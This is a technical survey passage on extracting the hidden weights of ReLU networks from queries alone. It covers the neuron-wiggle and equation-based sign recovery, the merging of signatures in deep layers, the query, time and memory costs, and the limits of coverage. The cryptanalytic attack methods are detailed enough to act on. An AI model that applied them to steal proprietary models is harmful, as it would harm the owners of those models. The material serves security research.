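At (3, 0), a step of ε in the x direction changes p by −ε, q by −ε/3 and the output by −2ε. A step of ε in the y direction changes them by 3ε, 7ε/3 and 6ε. The coefficients a and b of p and q must therefore satisfy

−a − b/3 = −2 and 3a + 7b/3 = 6.

The solution is a = 2 and b = 0, so v₁ is active at (3, 0) and v₂ is inactive. Both p and q are positive there, so p has the right sign and q has the wrong one. This agrees with v₁ = 2p and v₂ = −3q.

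In a deeper network, a coefficient can also be zero because later layers block an active neuron. Repeating the calculation at another input guards against this.

The system has a unique solution only if the attacker can move the layer's inputs in at least as many independent directions as the layer has neurons. The number of these directions, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues call the degrees of freedom, equals the rank of Γ, the local linear map of the earlier layers. The first layer of the example network fails this condition because two input coordinates give only two equations for three neurons.

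The condition is also hard to meet in deep networks. About half the neurons in a typical layer are inactive, and later layers can't restore a direction that an earlier layer has removed. On random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, the rank averaged 127 after the first layer, 80 after the second and 68 from the fourth onwards. The rank levels off because each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions, so switching off half the neurons rarely removes half of those directions.

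The method therefore suits contractive networks in which each layer is about half as wide as the one before. The first two layers are an exception because, if the network isn't expansive, the attacker can usually find an input that activates every first-layer neuron, which gives the second layer enough degrees of freedom. Liu and colleagues, however, write that the method usually works only for the first layer.

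### The neuron wiggle

For layers that fail the rank condition, Canales-Martínez and colleagues devised a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. Starting at a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker changes the layer's inputs slightly in the direction of the neuron's weights, or as close to it as the degrees of freedom allow. This is likely to change the target neuron's value more than any other neuron's. The attacker then makes the same change in the opposite direction.

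A neuron is active on one side of its critical point, where a change in its value can reach the output, and inactive on the other, where the ReLU blocks that change. The attacker therefore assumes that the neuron is active on the side where the output changes more. The attacker can choose the direction without knowing the sign, because reversing the weight vector only swaps the two sides.

The test works for u₁ at (2, −3), where the output is −6. The weights of u₁ are (1, 1), so the attacker steps to (2 + ε, −3 + ε) and (2 − ε, −3 − ε). The output rises by 6ε on the first side and stays the same on the second, so u₁ is active on the first side. The only other active first-layer neuron is u₂, whose weights (1, −1) are perpendicular to the step, so its value doesn't change.

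At (−6, 5), the same test gives the wrong answer because u₃ is active there and the step changes it too. The output moves by 6.5ε on the side where u₁ is active and by 12.5ε on the other.

In general, one side shows the combined effect of the target neuron and the other active neurons, and the opposite side shows only the effect of the others. If the target's effect has the same sign as the others' combined effect, the test is always right. If the signs are opposite, it is right only when the target's effect is more than twice as large. At (−6, 5), the effects are 6ε and −12.5ε.

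The attacker therefore repeats the test at many critical points and takes the majority answer. The coefficients that link a neuron to the output vary from one linear region to another, so errors should usually be in the minority. The confidence level is the share of tests that agree with the majority, from 0.5 to 1. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 critical points per neuron and re-examined the 10% of neurons with the lowest confidence.

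They also gave a rough argument for why the test should improve with width. In n dimensions, two random unit vectors have a dot product of about 1/√n. If a wiggle moves the target neuron by 1, it moves each of the others by about 1/√n, and n such changes have a combined length of about 1. The target's effect is then similar in size to the combined effect of the others. With only d degrees of freedom, the target's effect shrinks to about √(d/n) of that size, or roughly half for the 68 directions and 256 neurons above.

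Because this loss is gradual, the wiggle works on some expansive networks. It recovered every sign in the first two layers of a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons.

Narrow layers are harder, because their weight vectors are less likely to be close to perpendicular. The neuron u₃ is an extreme case. At (2, 2), its wiggle changes the output by 1.5ε on the active side and 10ε on the inactive side. The changes are 13.5ε and 22ε at (4, 1.5), and 15.5ε and 27ε at (12, −0.5). These three points represent every stretch of u₃'s boundary that produces a visible crease, and all three give the wrong sign. However many critical points the attacker tests, they will get the wrong sign for u₃ with a confidence of 1.

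### A separate method for the last hidden layer

In the last hidden layer, the wiggle may give the wrong sign for a neuron with a small outgoing weight at almost every critical point, because the weights from this layer to the output are the same for every input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used these fixed weights to recover the layer's signs in a different way.

The attacker first finds each neuron's output coefficient by taking a second difference at one of the neuron's critical points and dividing it by the change in the neuron's recovered value. The second difference doesn't depend on the unknown sign. In the example, the coefficients are 2 for p and −3 for q.

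The attacker then writes the output of the first neuron as s₁ max(p, 0) + (1 − s₁) max(−p, 0), where s₁ is 1 if p has the right sign and 0 otherwise. The second neuron's output has the same form, with s₂ and q. This makes the network's output linear in s₁, s₂ and the output bias b, so three inputs are enough to solve for them.

| Input | p | q | Output | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 11/3 | 5 | 2s₁ − 11s₂ + b = 5 |
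| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 11 | 8s₁ − 18s₂ + b = 11 |
| (5, 0) | −1 | 3 | 3 | 2(1 − s₁) − 9s₂ + b = 3 |

The solution is s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 and b = 3. As before, p has the right sign and q has to be reversed.

### Costs, and the run on eight layers of 256 neurons

In the table, n is the number of neurons in the layer, s is the number of wiggle tests per neuron, and d is the larger of n and the number of network inputs.

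| Method | Queries per layer | Operations per layer | Queries for n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | n + 1 | O(n³) | 257 |
| Neuron wiggle | 3sn | O(snd³) | 153,600 with s = 200 |
| Last hidden layer | 4n + 1 | O(nd³) | 1,025 |

Canales-Martínez and colleagues also give O(sn³) for the wiggle in one place, but their figure of O(d³) per critical point leads to the bound in the table, which Foerster and colleagues also use. The query formulas leave out some practical requirements. With limited precision, a step must be large enough to measure, and the attack needs extra queries to check that the step hasn't crossed another boundary. Foerster and colleagues count five queries per wiggle test instead of three.

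Judging by what they store, none of the three methods needs much memory. At 8 bytes per number, the system of equations for 256 neurons takes about half a megabyte, and a local map from 3,072 inputs to 256 neurons takes about 6 megabytes.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the methods on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. They started with the correct signatures for every layer. Solving the system of equations recovered the signs in each of the first two layers in 16 seconds, and the method for the last hidden layer took 189 seconds. For layers three to seven, they used the wiggle, which took an average of 234 seconds per neuron.

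Their headline time of 32 minutes is projected from these averages, at four minutes per layer with one neuron on each of 256 cores. Using the faster methods on the three layers where they apply would reduce this to about 23 minutes. However, a layer takes as long as its slowest neuron, and one neuron in the seventh layer took 684 seconds, more than 11 minutes.

The projection is also unreliable for other network sizes. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe the wiggle's running time as approximately cubic in the number of inputs, so going from 256 to 3,072 inputs should multiply it by about 1,728. In their tests on artificial networks, the time per neuron only tripled, from 37 to 114 seconds, probably because fixed costs dominate at these sizes.

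Canales-Martínez and colleagues checked the wiggle's accuracy by running it on all eight layers of the CIFAR-10 network. It got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, including three in the seventh layer, where their attack relied on it. All ten were low-confidence results, and the researchers expected that testing more critical points would correct them.

### Neurons that more tests don't fix

Foerster and colleagues tested this expectation by combining the signature code of Carlini and colleagues with the sign code of Canales-Martínez and colleagues. A neuron's confidence settled after about 10 tests, and running more than 15 barely increased the number of correct signs. Correctly recovered neurons typically had a confidence above 0.75, while incorrectly recovered ones averaged 0.64.

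The difficult neurons tend to have weights close to those of others in the same layer, so a wiggle can't change one neuron's value without changing its neighbors' values too. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by altering the weights of two such neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits. Moving a neuron's weights away from its neighbors' weights produced the correct sign with high confidence, while moving them closer produced the wrong sign, also with high confidence, as happens with u₃ in the example.

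Since extra tests achieved so little, Foerster and colleagues cut the number from 200 to 15. This made sign recovery between 11 and 16.4 times faster on their test networks. Most of the gain comes from doing fewer tests, since 200 divided by 15 is 13.3. The largest speed-up was on a layer of five neurons, where the time fell from 0.82 to 0.05 seconds. Their abstract gives a lower maximum of 14.8 times.

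For neurons whose signs are doubtful, the attacker returns to exhaustive search, starting a separate signature recovery of the next layer for each combination of the doubtful signs and stopping those that produce errors. The errors show up when the attacker repeatedly fails to find a difference between the two sides of a supposed critical point. About 100 queries are enough to strongly indicate that a signature is wrong.

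With k doubtful neurons, the attacker needs up to 2^k signature recoveries. Foerster and colleagues found at most 10 doubtful or wrong neurons per layer in their tests, which would mean up to 1,024 recoveries. Running them in parallel saves time but multiplies the memory use, since each stores its own critical points and partial signatures.

The search also depends on marking the right neurons as doubtful. Foerster and colleagues treat neurons with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6 as doubtful, which must miss some errors if wrong signs have an average confidence of 0.64. Liu and colleagues describe the recommended cut-off as 0.75. A higher cut-off catches more errors, but each additional doubtful neuron doubles the number of sign combinations to search. Neither cut-off would catch a neuron like u₃.

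Sign recovery was no longer the slowest step even before the reduction to 15 tests. In the second layer of a 100-50-50-1 network, Foerster and colleagues measured 207 seconds for signatures and 20 seconds for signs with the original 200 tests. Their changes reduced these times to 187 and 1.8 seconds. Faster sign recovery therefore had little effect on the total time, which typically improved by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. The largest overall gain, a factor of 2.5 on one network, came mainly from faster signature recovery.

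### Using confident signs to complete the equations

Liu and colleagues avoid the return to exhaustive search by combining the wiggle with the system of equations. They first run the wiggle on every neuron. Then, at a chosen input, they take the neuron they are most confident is inactive and set its coefficient to zero, which removes one unknown. They repeat this until the system has a unique solution, which gives the remaining signs. The input must have enough inactive neurons to make up for the missing rank, and they found such inputs easily by sending random points through the layers they had already recovered.

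This can correct the sign of u₃ in the example. Suppose the wiggle has given the right sign for u₂, as it does at (2, 0) and (4, 2). At (1, 1), u₂ is then known to be inactive. The signatures of u₁ and u₃ are (1, 1) and (1, 4), and the slope of the output is (2, 2), so their coefficients a and c must satisfy

a + c = 2 and a + 4c = 2.

The solution is a = 2 and c = 0, so u₃ is inactive at (1, 1). This gives the correct sign, even though every wiggle test on u₃ gave the wrong one.

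The calculation depends on the first sign being right. If the attacker instead used the sign the wiggle gives for u₃, they would treat u₃ as inactive at (2, 3), where it is actually active. They would then set its coefficient to zero there, which would make u₂ appear active and give u₂ the wrong sign as well.

Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of these confident signs that the attack needs. The unknown coefficients depend only on which neurons are active in the target layer and the layers after it. Inputs that differ only in which earlier neurons are active therefore give equations in the same unknowns, and the attacker can combine these equations into one larger system with a higher rank. Sometimes this system has enough equations to recover all the signs without the wiggle.

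They propose two ways to choose where to do this. The extension strategy looks for a large zone in which the target layer and later layers keep the same active neurons while those in earlier layers change. The confidence strategy starts from an input with a high rank and many confidently inactive neurons, then adds equations from nearby regions. The extension strategy works best in deep layers, where such zones are larger, and the confidence strategy in early layers, where the rank is still high.

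On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 8 neurons, the wiggle alone recovered 44 of the 56 signs in layers two to eight, and the combined method recovered all 56. The next table compares the methods on the architecture that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used, with 3,072 inputs and eight layers of 256 neurons. It lists the lowest confidence each method relied on in each layer and the total number of wrong signs.

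| Layer | Wiggle alone | Combined, confidence strategy | Combined, extension strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Wrong signs in total | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The wiggle made 15 errors among the 1,792 neurons in these layers, a rate below 1%. But the errors fall in layers five, seven and eight, and those in layer five alone would stop an attack that had to build on its own results. In both comparisons, Liu and colleagues assumed that all earlier layers were correct.

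The paper describes the combined method's confidence as high, but in several layers the method relied on signs with confidence below the 0.75 cut-off, including one at 0.56. It succeeded because the signs it used happened to be right. These results don't guarantee that it will always avoid using a neuron whose sign is wrong despite high confidence.

The combined method is fast but can take many queries. When Liu and colleagues used it in an end-to-end attack on the network with layers of 8 neurons, sign recovery took about 4 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 43 minutes for signatures. But it used 2^26.77 queries (about 114 million), nearly two-fifths of the attack's total. Running 200 wiggle tests on each of the network's 64 hidden neurons would take only 38,400 queries by the formula above. Most of the difference probably comes from finding critical points and suitable zones, which the formula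 doesn't count.

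## Combining evidence in deeper layers: time and memory

Until 2025, attacks that used only queries stopped at about the third hidden layer. Foerster and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. But on a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in layer four and none in layer eight, after more than 36 hours on each layer. Liu and colleagues traced the failure in deeper layers to the signature step. The equations for a neuron often leave some of its weights undetermined, and critical points of deeper neurons are mistaken for those of the layer under attack.

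### Too few independent equations

To recover a neuron in layer i, the attacker measures the change of slope at a critical point and solves for the weights using Γ, the local linear map of the layers before it. Let aⱼ be the number of active neurons in layer j at that point. There is one unknown weight for each active neuron in the previous layer, so Γ needs a rank of aᵢ₋₁. But Γ is a product of matrices, and a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. With d₀ inputs, this gives

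rank(Γ) ≤ min(d₀, a₁, a₂, …, aᵢ₋₁).

If any earlier layer has fewer active neurons than layer i − 1, the equations have many solutions. This is rank deficiency.

In the 2-3-2-1 example network, the two inputs are the bottleneck. At (8, 1.75), a critical point of v₁, all three first-layer neurons are active and the slope changes by (−2.5, 4). That gives two equations for three weights:

a + b + 0.5c = −2.5 and a − b + 2c = 4.

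The true weights, (2, −4, −1), satisfy both equations, but so does (2, −4, −1) plus any multiple of (−5, 3, 4). A least-squares routine usually returns the shortest solution, here (−0.6, −2.44, 1.08), which fits the measurements perfectly but matches no neuron in the network.

The risk grows with depth because every additional layer is another possible bottleneck. As a simple model, suppose each layer has 8 neurons, each active independently with probability one half. In an attack on layer i, the chance that some earlier layer has fewer active neurons than layer i − 1 is then 40% for i = 3, 56% for i = 4 and 77% for i = 8. In very wide layers ties are rare, so the chance is close to 1 − 1/(i − 1).

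Results on trained networks can be much worse than this model predicts. Liu and colleagues tested the original method on layer four of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 8 neurons, and only 6% of the critical points gave both enough rank and a correct signature. Greater width doesn't remove the problem. In Canales-Martínez and colleagues' 256-neuron network, the rank is about 68, well below the roughly 128 neurons active in a typical layer.

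### Intersecting solution spaces in pairs

A critical point with too little rank still narrows down the weights. All the solutions at that point form a solution space, and the true row of weights lies somewhere in it. Another critical point of the same neuron gives a different solution space that also contains the true row, up to scale. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the row where the two spaces meet:

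1. At a critical point x, find one solution L and a basis e₁, …, eₖ of the free directions, which are the changes to the weights that leave the equations satisfied.
2. Do the same at another critical point x′, which gives L′ and f₁, …, fᵣ.
3. Keep only the entries for previous-layer neurons that are active at both points, and call their number ℓ.
4. Solve L + μ₁e₁ + … + μₖeₖ = λL′ + λ₁f₁ + … + λᵣfᵣ for the μs, the λs and the scale factor λ.
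5. Merge the two points if a solution exists and ℓ > 1 + k + r.

The last inequality is the merging condition. The system has ℓ equations and 1 + k + r unknowns. If ℓ is at most 1 + k + r, the system normally has a solution even for points of two unrelated neurons, but if ℓ is larger, a solution is very unlikely unless the points belong to the same neuron.

The example network shows why the condition is necessary. At (4, 0), another critical point of v₁, only u₁ and u₂ are active, and their weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. Intersecting this constraint with the solution space at (8, 1.75) gives (2, −4, −1). But (7, −1), a critical point of v₂, has the same two active neurons, with weights in the ratio −3 to 4. Intersecting that constraint with the same space also gives a solution, proportional to (1, −4/3, −9/14), which belongs to neither v₁ nor v₂. In both cases ℓ = 2, k = 1 and r = 0, so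 the condition fails and the attack rejects both the correct merger and the false one.

The condition is easier to meet in wider layers. Suppose that six of eight neurons are active at each point, five of them at both, and that the ranks are 5 and 4. Then k = 1 and r = 2, and the condition holds because 5 > 4. It would fail if only four neurons were active at both points.

Abad and colleagues describe the same test for networks with several outputs. They expect two unrelated solution spaces to meet only at zero if their dimensions add up to less than the number of shared entries. This condition requires one more spare equation than Liu and colleagues do. When it holds, a one-dimensional intersection most likely gives the signature, even if both points were rank-deficient.

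In layer four of the 784-input network, pairwise intersection let Liu and colleagues use at least 90% of the target layer's critical points instead of 6%.

### Critical points from deeper layers

The second failure occurs when a false signature recurs, like v₁'s (1, 1) in the small example, and so is mistaken for a target-layer neuron's signature.

The same thing happens in larger networks. When the same neurons are active at two critical points of a deeper neuron, in every layer from the target layer up to that neuron, a single matrix M describes the layers in between at both points. An attacker who mistakes the deeper neuron, with weight row y, for a target-layer neuron then finds parts of the row Mᵀy at both points. The two parts agree wherever they overlap, so the attacker merges them.

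Such false groups, or noise, are worst in narrow, deep networks. In narrow networks, the critical points from deeper layers fall into fewer, larger groups, and in a deep network only a small share of all critical points belongs to the target layer. With 3,000 critical points in layer four of the 784-input network, four of the eight largest groups came from deeper layers, so the original rule of keeping the eight largest would have made half the layer's recovered neurons false.

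Liu and colleagues first test individual points. They use the slope change at a critical point to extend the flat piece of boundary until it meets the boundary of a neuron they have already recovered. If the point belongs to the target layer, its boundary can't bend before that meeting point. They compute 100 such meeting points and query the network to check that the boundary passes through each. If it misses any of them, the boundary bent at a neuron not yet recovered, so the point belongs to a deeper layer.

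In an attack on the first layer of the example, the attacker predicts from the point (0, 0) that a boundary runs along x + y = 0. There is a crease at (−2, 2), as predicted, but none at (−5, 5), because v₁'s boundary turns at (−10/3, 10/3), so the attacker rejects (0, 0). If every check had fallen on the straight stretch, the point would have passed the test. In the layer-four experiment, the test removed one false group but left four large ones.

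The remaining filters act on whole groups. Rejected points are still useful here, because a group that merges with many of them probably comes from a deeper layer too. Liu and colleagues define a noise ratio,

τ = (number of mergers with rejected points) / (number of points in the group).

They drop a group in any of these cases:

- It has less than a tenth as many points as the largest group.
- Its τ exceeds 0.1 in networks of width 8, or 0.2 in networks of width 16.
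- Its τ is above zero and at least half of its entries are missing.

Missing entries suggest that a group is false, because false groups form only among points with the same active neurons in the intermediate layers and so rarely yield a full row. After intersection and filtering, every remaining group in the layer-four experiment belonged to the target layer. The only missing neuron was always off.

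These thresholds come from trials on particular networks, and an attacker facing a different width would have to choose new thresholds without knowing the right answer. The filters can also discard a correct neuron. If a deeper neuron has a critical point where only one target-layer neuron is active, every path to the deeper neuron runs through that target neuron, and the attacker recovers the target neuron's true weights from a point in the wrong layer. The target neuron's τ then rises even though its recovered weights are correct. Liu and colleagues found two such neurons. When calculating τ, they ignore a rejected point if all the neurons they are already sure of are inactive there.

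### Column normalization

Intersections only work if the solution spaces are accurate. Even correctly recovered layers can make them inaccurate, because each recovered neuron carries an unknown scale factor and these factors can differ greatly. In layer two of a network with 784 inputs and layers of 8 neurons, Liu and colleagues found factors from 0.56 to 161.71, excluding a neuron with a factor of zero. The columns of the next layer's equations then differ in size by a factor of almost 289, and rounding errors overwhelm the smaller columns.

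Column normalization scales the columns to a similar size before solving, then undoes the scaling. This table shows its effect on the weights of one layer-three neuron, each divided by the first weight.

| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0.92 | −1.08 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 1.25 |
| Without normalization | 0.95 | −1.13 | 0.76 | −0.54 | 1.24 |
| With normalization | 0.92 | −1.08 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 1.25 |

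Errors of a few percent are too large for the original merging test, which required entries to agree to within 10⁻⁵. Normalization needs no queries and very little computation.

### More points, many more pairs

Each critical point takes about eight queries per input coordinate to collect, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of points. The work of combining the points grows faster, because the attacker has to compare each point with all the others. There are 4,498,500 pairs for 3,000 points and about 18 million for 6,000.

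Intersecting three spaces at a time would let the attack use more of the critical points. If each point leaves k free directions and all the points share ℓ active neurons, a pair needs ℓ > 1 + 2k, while counting equations and unknowns for a triple gives ℓ > 1 + 1.5k. But 3,000 points form 4,495,501,000 triples, about a thousand times as many as pairs. Liu and colleagues use pairs because triples slow the attack down considerably, and they accept leaving some critical points unused.

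They also repeated their attacks on single layers with twice as many points, which directly measures the tradeoff. Both networks have 784 inputs and eight hidden layers.

| Width and layer | Queries, 3,000 points | Queries, 6,000 points | Time, 3,000 points | Time, 6,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 8, layer 2 | 2^24.21 | 2^25.21 | 7 min | 14 min |
| Width 8, layer 8 | 2^25.63 | 2^26.18 | 37 min | 56 min |
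| Width 16, layer 2 | 2^24.22 | 2^25.22 | 26 min | 55 min |
| Width 16, layer 8 | 2^26.95 | 2^27.23 | 3 h 56 min | 5 h 1 min |

The number of queries exactly doubles in layer two. It grows by less in layer eight, probably because the search for missing entries uses many of the queries there, and that search doesn't depend on the number of points collected at the start.

The times also roughly double or grow by less, although the number of pairs quadruples, so comparing pairs can't take up most of the time at this size. By a rough estimate, if one comparison takes about d³ operations for a layer of width d, the 4.5 million pairs at width 8 need only 2.3 billion operations, which efficient code can do in seconds. The time spent comparing pairs does grow quadratically, but these networks are too small for that growth to be visible in the total times.

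Comparing points becomes a serious computational problem at realistic widths. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points to attack layer four of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons. Those points form about 5 billion pairs, more than the number of triples among 3,000 points. By the same d³ estimate, comparing them takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, some 36 million times as many as at width 8. The researchers ran into hardware limits before they had enough signatures for a reasonable number of mergers. Attacks on hard-label oracles have the same problem. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the time complexity of grouping n points in the leading attack as O(n²d³) and blame it for "huge runtime in practice".

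Spending queries to save time is one way out. Only about 12% of the 100,000 points belonged to layer four, so most comparisons were wasted. Liu and colleagues noticed that the false weights from deeper points have a different spread from true ones, because each false weight adds up the contributions of many paths. In their simplified model, where half the neurons are active and the weights have mean zero and variance σ², a neuron L layers too deep gives entries with variance

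σ²(dσ²/2)^L.

Discarding points whose entries vary too much raised layer four's share to as much as 26.5%. For the same number of layer-four points, that means at least five times fewer comparisons, although the hardware limits prevented measurement of the speed-up. With a filter that removed 90% of all points but only half of the useful ones, the attacker would make twice as many queries but do 25 times fewer comparisons. By the formula, the variances are equal when σ² is 2/d, so the filter works only if the network's weights don't have that variance.

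Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, sort the points before computing any signatures. They search along three parallel lines in one plane. A first-layer boundary is flat, so it crosses the three lines at points that lie on a straight line, while the crossings of a bent boundary generally don't. If the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons, they can apply the same idea to layer two by searching only where every first-layer neuron is active.

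On the 784-input network with layers of 8 neurons, signature recovery took 1.7% of the time and 3.2% of the queries of existing methods for layer one, and 3.7% of the time and 0.1% of the queries for layer two. These are the two easiest layers. In Liu and colleagues' separate attacks on the same architecture, they account for only about 11% of the signature queries and 8% of the time for all eight hidden layers, so even eliminating the work on both would leave most of the queries and time.

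### What fills the memory

Liu and colleagues could not repeat the 6,000-point experiment on their network with 3,072 inputs because it reached the memory limit. Their results include no memory figures, so the amounts below are estimates from the matrix sizes, at 8 bytes per number.

| Stored item | Numbers per point | 6,000 points, 3,072 inputs, width 8 | 100,000 points, 784 inputs, width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
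| Critical point and slope change | 2d₀ | 0.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Local map Γ | d₀ × width | 1.2 GB | 161 GB |
| Solution and free directions | up to width² | 0.003 GB | 52 GB |
| The 100 points of the bend test | 100d₀ | 14.7 GB | 63 GB |

The first three items come to about 1.5 gigabytes for the run that failed, which an ordinary desktop computer can hold. The bend test is a more likely cause. A program that kept all its test points would need 14.7 gigabytes for 6,000 critical points and half that for 3,000. A machine with 16 gigabytes could hold the smaller run but probably not the larger one. Temporary copies or the results of 18 million comparisons could also make the larger run too big for memory.

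This estimate suggests that the memory limit comes more from the program than from the method. The attacker can discard the test points once a critical point passes. The attacker doesn't need to keep the local map either, because a few matrix multiplications can rebuild it from the list of active neurons. For eight layers of 8 neurons, that list takes 8 bytes, while the map with 3,072 inputs takes 197 kilobytes.

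At width 256, storing every map would take about 161 gigabytes, and even the compressed solution spaces could take up to 52 gigabytes. This memory grows linearly with the number of points, but the number of comparisons grows quadratically, so at a fixed width a large enough attack is limited by time rather than memory.

### The end-to-end runs

When Liu and colleagues first tried to work from queries alone, rounding errors accumulated from layer to layer. Their attack on the 784-input network with layers of 8 neurons gave wrong signatures by layer five, and the attacks on their other two networks stopped at layer three. The revised attack used column normalization, the other improvements to precision and the combined sign method, and it got through all eight hidden layers of both networks of width 8.

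For the CIFAR-10 network, with 3,072 inputs, signature recovery took 19 hours and 18 minutes and about 720 million (2^29.42) queries. For the digit classifier, with 784 inputs, it took 1 hour and 43 minutes and roughly 180 million queries. The CIFAR-10 network has about four times as many inputs and needed about four times as many queries, but recovery took about eleven times as long. A likely reason is that each query takes longer to compute when the input is longer.

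The end-to-end attack stopped at layer seven of the network with layers of 16 neurons and did not recover the rest. Liu and colleagues could recover layers seven and eight of such a network when they started from correct earlier layers, so the signature method itself doesn't fail at that width.

Depth limits the attack more firmly. On a network with 16 hidden layers of 8 neurons, the filters became less reliable and the intersections much slower. In the last four layers, the equations at a critical point almost always had rank 1, and the attack recovered nothing. It failed there because a rank-1 point with *a* active neurons leaves *a* − 1 free directions, so two such points can never share enough active neurons to satisfy the merging condition. Liu and colleagues expect wider networks to avoid this collapse but have not shown it. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of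 Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also describes very deep architectures as still difficult for its method.

### How 99.9% of the weights can mean 73% coverage

In the end-to-end run on the CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues recovered about 99.9% of the effective weights, but coverage was only about 73%. They call a weight effective if the neurons at both its ends are active on at least one input. Coverage is the share of inputs on which no missing weight connects two active neurons, and they estimate it by sending random inputs through the network.

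Suppose an attacker of the example network fails to recover the weight of −1 from u₃ to v₁ and sets it to zero in the copy. The copy is still exact at (0, 0), where u₃ is inactive. At (2, 3), u₃ and v₁ are both active, and the copy returns 13 instead of 11. The coverage is the share of inputs on which the copy is exact.

The share of recovered weights looks high mainly because of the first layer. With 3,072 inputs and layers of 8 neurons, 24,576 of the 25,032 weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Failing to recover 25 of the 456 weights in the later layers, more than 5% of them, would lower the overall share by only 0.1 percentage points.

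The next table shows the results of separate attacks on each layer. Each attack used 3,000 critical points and started from correct earlier layers. The first figure in each cell is the share of weights that the attack recovered or could safely set to zero, and the second is the coverage.

| Layer | 3,072 inputs, width 8 | 784 inputs, width 8 | 784 inputs, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
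| 3 | 90.63% / 98.99% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 98.44% / 99.45% | 100% / 100% | 99.61% / 93.32% |
| 5 | 93.75% / 97.93% | 90.63% / 93.73% | 99.22% / 99.42% |
| 6 | 92.19% / 95.02% | 93.75% / 93.73% | 97.27% / 98.66% |
| 7 | 95.31% / 97.09% | 90.63% / 76.32% | 98.83% / 90.53% |
| 8 | 93.75% / 95.93% | 95.31% / 88.58% | 95.31% / 89.28% |
| Whole network | 99.91% / 91.78% | 99.72% / 74.12% | 99.83% / 71.35% |

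The number of missing weights and the loss of coverage can move in opposite directions. In layer three of the first network, six of 64 weights are missing, but coverage falls by only one point. In layer four of the third network, a single missing weight out of 256 lowers coverage by nearly seven points. The loss depends on how often the two neurons that the weight connects are active together.

In the 784-input network of width 8, the attack failed to recover 115 weights, but 96 of them never affect the output, mostly because they connect to a neuron that is always off. Of the other 19, 11 belong to neurons whose critical points are hard to find. More queries would help with these, but the number needed is hard to predict because one neuron can be much harder to find than another that is active about equally often. In one pair with almost the same activity, one neuron's critical points turned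 up 2.4 times as often as the other's.

The other eight are what Liu and colleagues call unreachable active weights. For example, in a network with one input x, suppose an earlier neuron outputs u = max(0, x − 2) and a later one outputs v = max(0, x − 1 + cu), with c positive. The later neuron's only critical point is x = 1, where u is 0, so measurements there can't determine c. Yet c affects the output for every x above 2. One such weight is the main reason coverage in layer seven of the 784-input network fell to 76.32%. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to become rarer as the number of inputs grows, because boundaries are more likely to intersect in a high-dimensional space.

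Doubling the number of critical points to 6,000 therefore helped the 784-input network of width 16 much more than the one of width 8. At width 16, where all 25 harmful gaps came from hard-to-find critical points, the number of gaps fell to 7 and coverage rose from 71.35% to 79.53%. At width 8, gaps of this kind fell from 11 to 5, but all eight unreachable weights remained. Coverage there rose only from 74.12% to 74.78%, with about twice as many queries in most layers.

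## Methods that do not start from a known architecture

Every attack on deep networks described so far requires the attacker to know the number of layers and the width of each. A company that hides its weights may well hide these too. Some methods recover the architecture during extraction, but most of them still require part of it to be known in advance or have worked only on small networks.

### What the widths and the depth are for

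In layer-by-layer extraction, the attacker stops collecting critical points when the number of merged groups reaches the layer's width. If the attacker doesn't know the width, they see the number of groups rise and then level off, and have to guess whether any neurons are still missing.

That guess can be much too low. Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons each. From 100,000 critical points they got 189 groups with more than two members, so an attacker who took the number of groups as the width would have been 67 neurons short. Three of the groups came from deeper layers, so the attack had found at most 186 of the layer's 256 neurons.

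A missed neuron also disrupts recovery of the next layer. Suppose an attacker of the 2-3-2-1 example network has recovered u₁ and u₂ but missed u₃. At (−10/3, 5), a critical point of v₁, v₁'s boundary is vertical. It runs down to (−10/3, 10/3) and turns there, where it meets u₃'s boundary. The attacker does not know about u₃, so they expect v₁'s boundary to continue straight down to u₁'s line at (−10/3, 7/3). The usual test for deeper neurons finds no crease at the predicted point, so the attacker wrongly assigns v₁ to a later layer.

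Knowing the depth lets the attacker recognize when only the last affine layer remains and finish the extraction by solving linear equations. Without it, the attacker can look for creases that the recovered neurons don't explain. In the example, the attacker still finds a crease at (0, 0) after recovering the first layer, so at least one neuron is missing. Finding no such crease is weaker evidence that every neuron has been recovered, because the search may have missed a crease.

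### Neurons that never switch

Even the true widths can mislead an attacker, because some neurons may stay active or stay inactive on every input the attacker tries. Liu and colleagues therefore define an effective architecture for a set of inputs S. It is the list of layer widths with the width of each hidden layer i replaced by nᵢ, the number of neurons in that layer that are active on some inputs in S and inactive on others.

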